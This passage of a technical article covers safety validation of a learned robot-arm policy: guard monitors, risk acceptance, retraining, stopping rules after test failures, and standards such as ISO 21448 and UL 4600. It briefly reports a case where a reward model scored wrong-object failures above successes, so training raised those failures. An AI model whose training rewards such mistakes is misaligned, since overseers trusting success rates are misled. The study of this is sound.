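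The developers could add a monitor that checks the lamp and the handle before the arm moves and asks the user to turn the mug if both are bad. The evidence would have to cover missed cases, false alarms and what happens after an alarm. If the monitor recognizes 95% of the bad scenes, the region contributes about 0.04%. Showing a detection rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence takes 59 correct detections out of 59 randomly chosen bad scenes. A monitor that wrongly stops the arm in 2% of ordinary scenes would interrupt it more often than the arm drops mugs, and users might switch the monitor off. If the monitor can interrupt a lift, it also needs tests of stopping with a full mug in the gripper.

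Bloomfield and colleagues allow a developer to **accept the risk** only if it is suitably insignificant, so the developer needs to estimate how often the failure occurs and how much harm it does. In a home that uses the arm three times a day, a 0.75% contribution to the failure rate means about eight dropped mugs a year on average. Reporting only that average would leave out the worst case, a kitchen with a permanently low lamp, where the arm would drop about 82 mugs a year if the handle points away in one attempt in ten.

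The developer also needs a standard of comparison. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from ISO 21448 for automatic emergency braking. The system must not brake by mistake more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Engineers estimate the human rate by dividing the total distance driven by the number of such collisions, which gives the average distance between them. A similar figure for mugs would need data on how often people drop them.

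**Retrain the policy.** This may remove the weakness without restricting the user, but it costs the most evidence.

| Response | New evidence needed | Do earlier random tests still count? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the domain | The robot rarely meets the excluded condition, and copes safely when it does | Yes, those inside the narrower domain |
| Add a guard | Detection rate, false alarms, safe stopping | Yes, for drops, if the guard acts only before the arm moves |
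| Accept the risk | Frequency, harm and a reasoned comparison | Yes |
| Retrain | A new search and new random tests | No |

### What retraining takes away

Retraining changes the whole network, so the random tests, the map of failure regions and the areas where the search found no failures all describe the old policy. They can still help decide where to test the new one, but they can't support a claim about it.

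Scenes used to repair the policy also lose their value as independent tests. If the developer trained on 67 failing scenes and the new policy succeeds in all of them, it may have learned only those scenes and still fail when the lamp hangs 2 cm lower. The developer can set some of the scenes aside before training, but the final evidence should come from new scenes drawn from the old failure region. The search also needs to run again over the whole space, because the failure region may have moved. The old failures are still a useful first check, since a policy that fails them needs no further testing before the next repair.

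Performance elsewhere can drop. Training on the scenes found by Q-DEG made all three VLA models worse at their default tasks. A repair can also make one kind of failure more common while the overall success rate improves. *CriticHack* (2026) tested policies on a physical Franka arm after further training that had not taken place on the robot. The training rewarded the policies with scores from Robometer, a model that rates what a robot did:

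| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer training | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Completion training, the comparison method | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The success rate rose after training with Robometer, but the arm took the wrong object almost three times as often. Robometer had given wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59 and successes 0.34, so the training rewarded the mistake. A developer who compared only success rates would have counted this as an improvement.

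Detecting a small drop in performance takes many tests. For an 80% chance of noticing that a policy's failure rate has risen from 1% to 2%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a developer needs about 1,800 random tests of each version. Differential stress testing can find examples of new failures sooner, but it can't show how common they are.

### How many tests after a failure?

A failure may also turn up in the random tests meant to support the final claim. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied this problem for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The target was 99% confidence that the probability of failure is below one in 1,000. If they treat every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before testing, reaching that target takes 4,602 tests with no failures.

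If the software fails during those tests, its developers must repair it. The regulator proposed treating the repaired software as new and requiring the same test again. Littlewood and Wright object that this ignores the early failure, which suggests poor software or a hard problem. Even a bad system will eventually pass the same test if it is repeated enough times.

They propose two rules. The bound rule keeps the original target and counts all the tests so far, including failed ones. It requires 6,635 tests in total after one failure, 8,402 after two and 10,041 after three. The prediction rule instead requires a 99% chance that the next 46 uses will all succeed. It also needs 4,602 tests if none fail, but 9,229 in total after one failure and 13,855 after two.

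| First failure at test | Further clean tests, bound rule | Further clean tests, prediction rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

Under the bound rule, a late failure makes the next test shorter than the first. The next test is always longer under the prediction rule, which Littlewood and Wright recommend for safety-critical systems.

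The prediction rule follows from a simple formula. After n clean tests, the chance that the next m uses all succeed is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

With one failure among the n tests, it becomes

n(n + 1) / ((n + m)(n + m + 1))

A target for the mug robot could be a failure probability below 1% with 95% confidence. This method requires 298 clean tests to meet it, one fewer than the classical calculation. After those tests, the chance of no dropped mug in the next 100 attempts is 299/399, or 75%. If the arm instead drops the mug at test 150 and the developer repairs the fault, the bound rule requires 322 further clean tests. The prediction rule requires 494 if its target is the same 75% chance over 100 attempts. At the 50 hardware trials a day that Gläßer and colleagues reported for Spot, these tests would take about six and ten days, respectively.

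Both rules assume that the repair leaves the failure probability unchanged. This is cautious if the repair worked, because the developer gets no credit for it. But Littlewood and Wright admit that the rules don't allow for a repair that makes the software worse, which is a serious gap for neural networks. Under the bound rule, a failure at test 4,602 means the repaired system needs only 2,033 more tests, so the claim rests mostly on the old system's successes. The prediction rule is the better choice for a retrained policy because it always requires more than 4,602 failure-free tests of the new version, enough to support the original claim without the old results.

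The tests must also be independent and drawn from the same conditions as real use, so failures found by a search don't go into these tables. A retrained policy needs at least the full clean test, but the rules don't specify how much longer that test should be when a search has found a failure.

Testers often group trials to save time, for example by running all the low-lamp scenes together. The order is then no longer random, so they can't stop at the first failure. They have to finish the batch, count the failures and look up the new total number of tests required. With one failure in a batch of 4,602, the bound rule requires 2,033 more tests, and with one more failure among those it requires another 1,767.

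### ISO 21448: known and unknown scenarios

No standard or law described here specifies which search algorithm to use or how many scenarios are enough. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. Most of the guidance on searching and coverage comes from standards for cars.

ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design or performance is inadequate. ISO (2022) includes inadequate AI-based algorithms in its scope but limits the standard to road vehicles. The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour:

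| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Repair, restrict or show that the risk is small enough | No action needed |
| Unknown | Find them, and show that the remaining risk is small enough | No action needed |

A search moves scenarios from the unknown row to the known row, and a successful repair then moves them to the right. A search can't show how much remains in the lower left cell.

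According to the summary by Betschinske and colleagues, the standard requires a systematic search for weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them. The search can be an analysis by engineers and need not be an algorithm. The developer must then show sufficient coverage of the relevant scenarios. For unknown hazards, the recommended methods include exploring real-world scenarios and running long-term tests with a fleet of vehicles. ISO also gives high-coverage test cases and the deliberate injection of triggering conditions as examples of suitable measures.

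*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) reports that ISO 21448 names no technique for generating scenarios and no metric for judging whether a set of them is complete, although it suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. However, *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes both ISO 21448 and UL 4600 as frameworks for defining and measuring coverage. The two descriptions are compatible if the manufacturer has to choose a coverage measure and justify it.

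Birkemeyer and colleagues reviewed 159 articles on generating driving scenarios and concluded that existing techniques did not meet the standard's requirements. The optimization-based methods, which are closest to falsification, concentrated on moving elements such as cars and pedestrians. Betschinske and colleagues examined ways to reduce road testing and found none that could fully replace it. The standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is now due for revision.

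### UL 4600 and the safety case

UL 4600 requires a safety case, its name for an assurance case. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), sets criteria for judging the result but mandates no specific method for most of the work. The current edition contains long lists of hazards and conditions that the developer must consider, including inaccurate simulation models, and UL warns that the lists are not exhaustive. A developer who works through a list has covered its items but not a scenario space.

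The standard does name some measurements. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that evidence for a vehicle's perception must include at least the rates of missed objects and false detections. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) adds that developers must keep checking the safety case with data from vehicles in use. For the mug robot, one safety performance indicator would be the share of attempts under a low lamp. If that share were 3% instead of 1%, the region would contribute 2.25% to the failure rate, and the claim of at most 1% would be false.

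*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that UL 4600 defines "safe" by reference to the safety case, so the developer who writes the case decides what the word means. A reader should therefore check what the case claims before checking its evidence.

### Robots, machinery and aircraft

ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots, with one part for the robot and one for its installation in a workplace. It relies on measures such as guards, protective stops and limits on speed and force, which work regardless of which program moves the arm. It does not require a failure search or a coverage test for learned policies, and it was not written for household robots.

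The EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 is binding law. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, although some of its rules took effect earlier. The *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, moved the date from 14 January. The regulation requires manufacturers to assess risks and meet general safety requirements, but it doesn't set a method for testing learned policies. It also excludes some household appliances, so a kitchen arm might come under other product rules.

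Two of its provisions are relevant to the responses to a found failure. *Regulation on machinery products*, the European Parliament's summary of the law, lists the machinery that an independent body must assess, including safety components that use machine learning and whose behaviour evolves by itself. A learned monitor that keeps training after installation could fall into this category, even if the policy it guards does not. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the regulation also defines "substantial modification" and requires those who modify machinery to assess the risk. Retraining a policy after sale could therefore create legal duties as well as a need for new tests.

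The EU's AI Act currently adds little for machinery. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, explain that a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus removed machinery from the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules in May 2026. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write AI safeguards into the Machinery Regulation. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani stress that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

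The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published the most specific guidance on learned systems. Its concept paper on machine learning, last issued in 2024, sets out "learning assurance", a process that covers the data and the training as well as the finished model. Applicants define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions completely, and test how the model behaves under disturbed inputs and adverse conditions. The guidance is not law, and it covers aviation systems that assist people or work with them.

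| Text | Status | Search | Coverage | Fixed test method for learned policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448:2022 | Voluntary, road vehicles | Required, with no set algorithm | Required, with no set metric | None |
| UL 4600, third edition | Voluntary, autonomous vehicles | No set algorithm | Lists of conditions to consider | None |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Voluntary, industrial robots | Not specified | Not specified | None |
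| EASA concept paper | Guidance, aviation | Tests in adverse conditions | Data must cover the operating conditions | Objectives, but no set algorithm |
| Machinery Regulation | Binding in the EU from 20 January 2027 | Not specified | Not specified | None |

A developer of a household VLA model can borrow the structure of ISO 21448 or UL 4600, but neither standard was written for household robots. Following either one would not by itself satisfy the law.

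### Should a clean search earn credit?

The argument for giving developers credit for a search is that it shows how they work. People who build a system tend to look for evidence that it is safe. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that developers guard against this bias by deliberately raising doubts about their own case and investigating them vigorously. A developer who ran a search, found 30 failures, repaired them and kept the records has given an assessor evidence of this practice, which a clean set of random tests can't provide. The 30 failures also prove that the search can find at least some kinds of fault. If assessors counted every found failure against the developer and ignored the effort of looking, developers would have a reason not to look.

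The argument against is that a search that finds no failures is easy to misread. "3,000 adversarial tests without a failure" sounds stronger than 300 random tests without one, but only the random tests bound the failure probability.

A developer can also weaken a search on purpose by leaving low lamps out of the scenario space, using a robustness score that doesn't change near the failures, or choosing among seeds. If a search finds a certain failure region 60% of the time, a developer who runs it with ten different seeds has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one run that misses it, and could publish only that run. The same thing can happen without bad intent, since a team under pressure may honestly believe that the runs with failures had a configuration error.

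The objection is right about numerical credit, but a search that finds no failures can still help answer a specific doubt, such as whether the arm drops mugs under low lamps, if the developer has measured how reliably the search detects that kind of failure. An assessor can choose the seeds and planted failures after the developer has fixed the search settings, so the developer can't tune the search to the test.

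Credit for diligence should depend on the whole record, including what the developer did about each failure. A search that found many failures and led to documented repairs is better evidence of a careful process than one that found none and came with no measure of how well it could detect them.

### What to record

An assessor can judge a search only if the report lets someone else repeat it and see what the developer left out. For the mug robot, the record would include:

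| Item | Example entry | What its absence could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario space | Handle 0 to 360°, lamp 20 to 100 cm, camera tilt ±10°, one steel mug, one instruction | Conditions that the search never varied |
| Budget | 3,000 simulated rollouts, fixed before the start | A search that stopped early because it was still clean |
| Algorithm and score | Bayesian optimization with all its settings, lifting height minus 10 cm | A score that gives no guidance near failures |
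| Seeds | All ten runs, including abandoned ones | A choice of the cleanest run |
| All failures | Every failing scene, with reasons for any that the developer rejected | Real failures dismissed as simulator artifacts |
| Reruns | 20 fresh rollouts per selected scene, with each result | Failures that were only bad luck, or repairs that only looked successful |
| Version | Identifiers for the model weights, robot software, simulator and success checker | Results from an older policy |
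| Response | Domain narrowed, guard added, risk accepted or policy retrained, with the new evidence | Failures that nobody dealt with |

The random tests need a separate entry that gives their own version number, the distribution they came from and the number of tests planned in advance. If the developer started the set of random tests more than once, the record should list every attempt.
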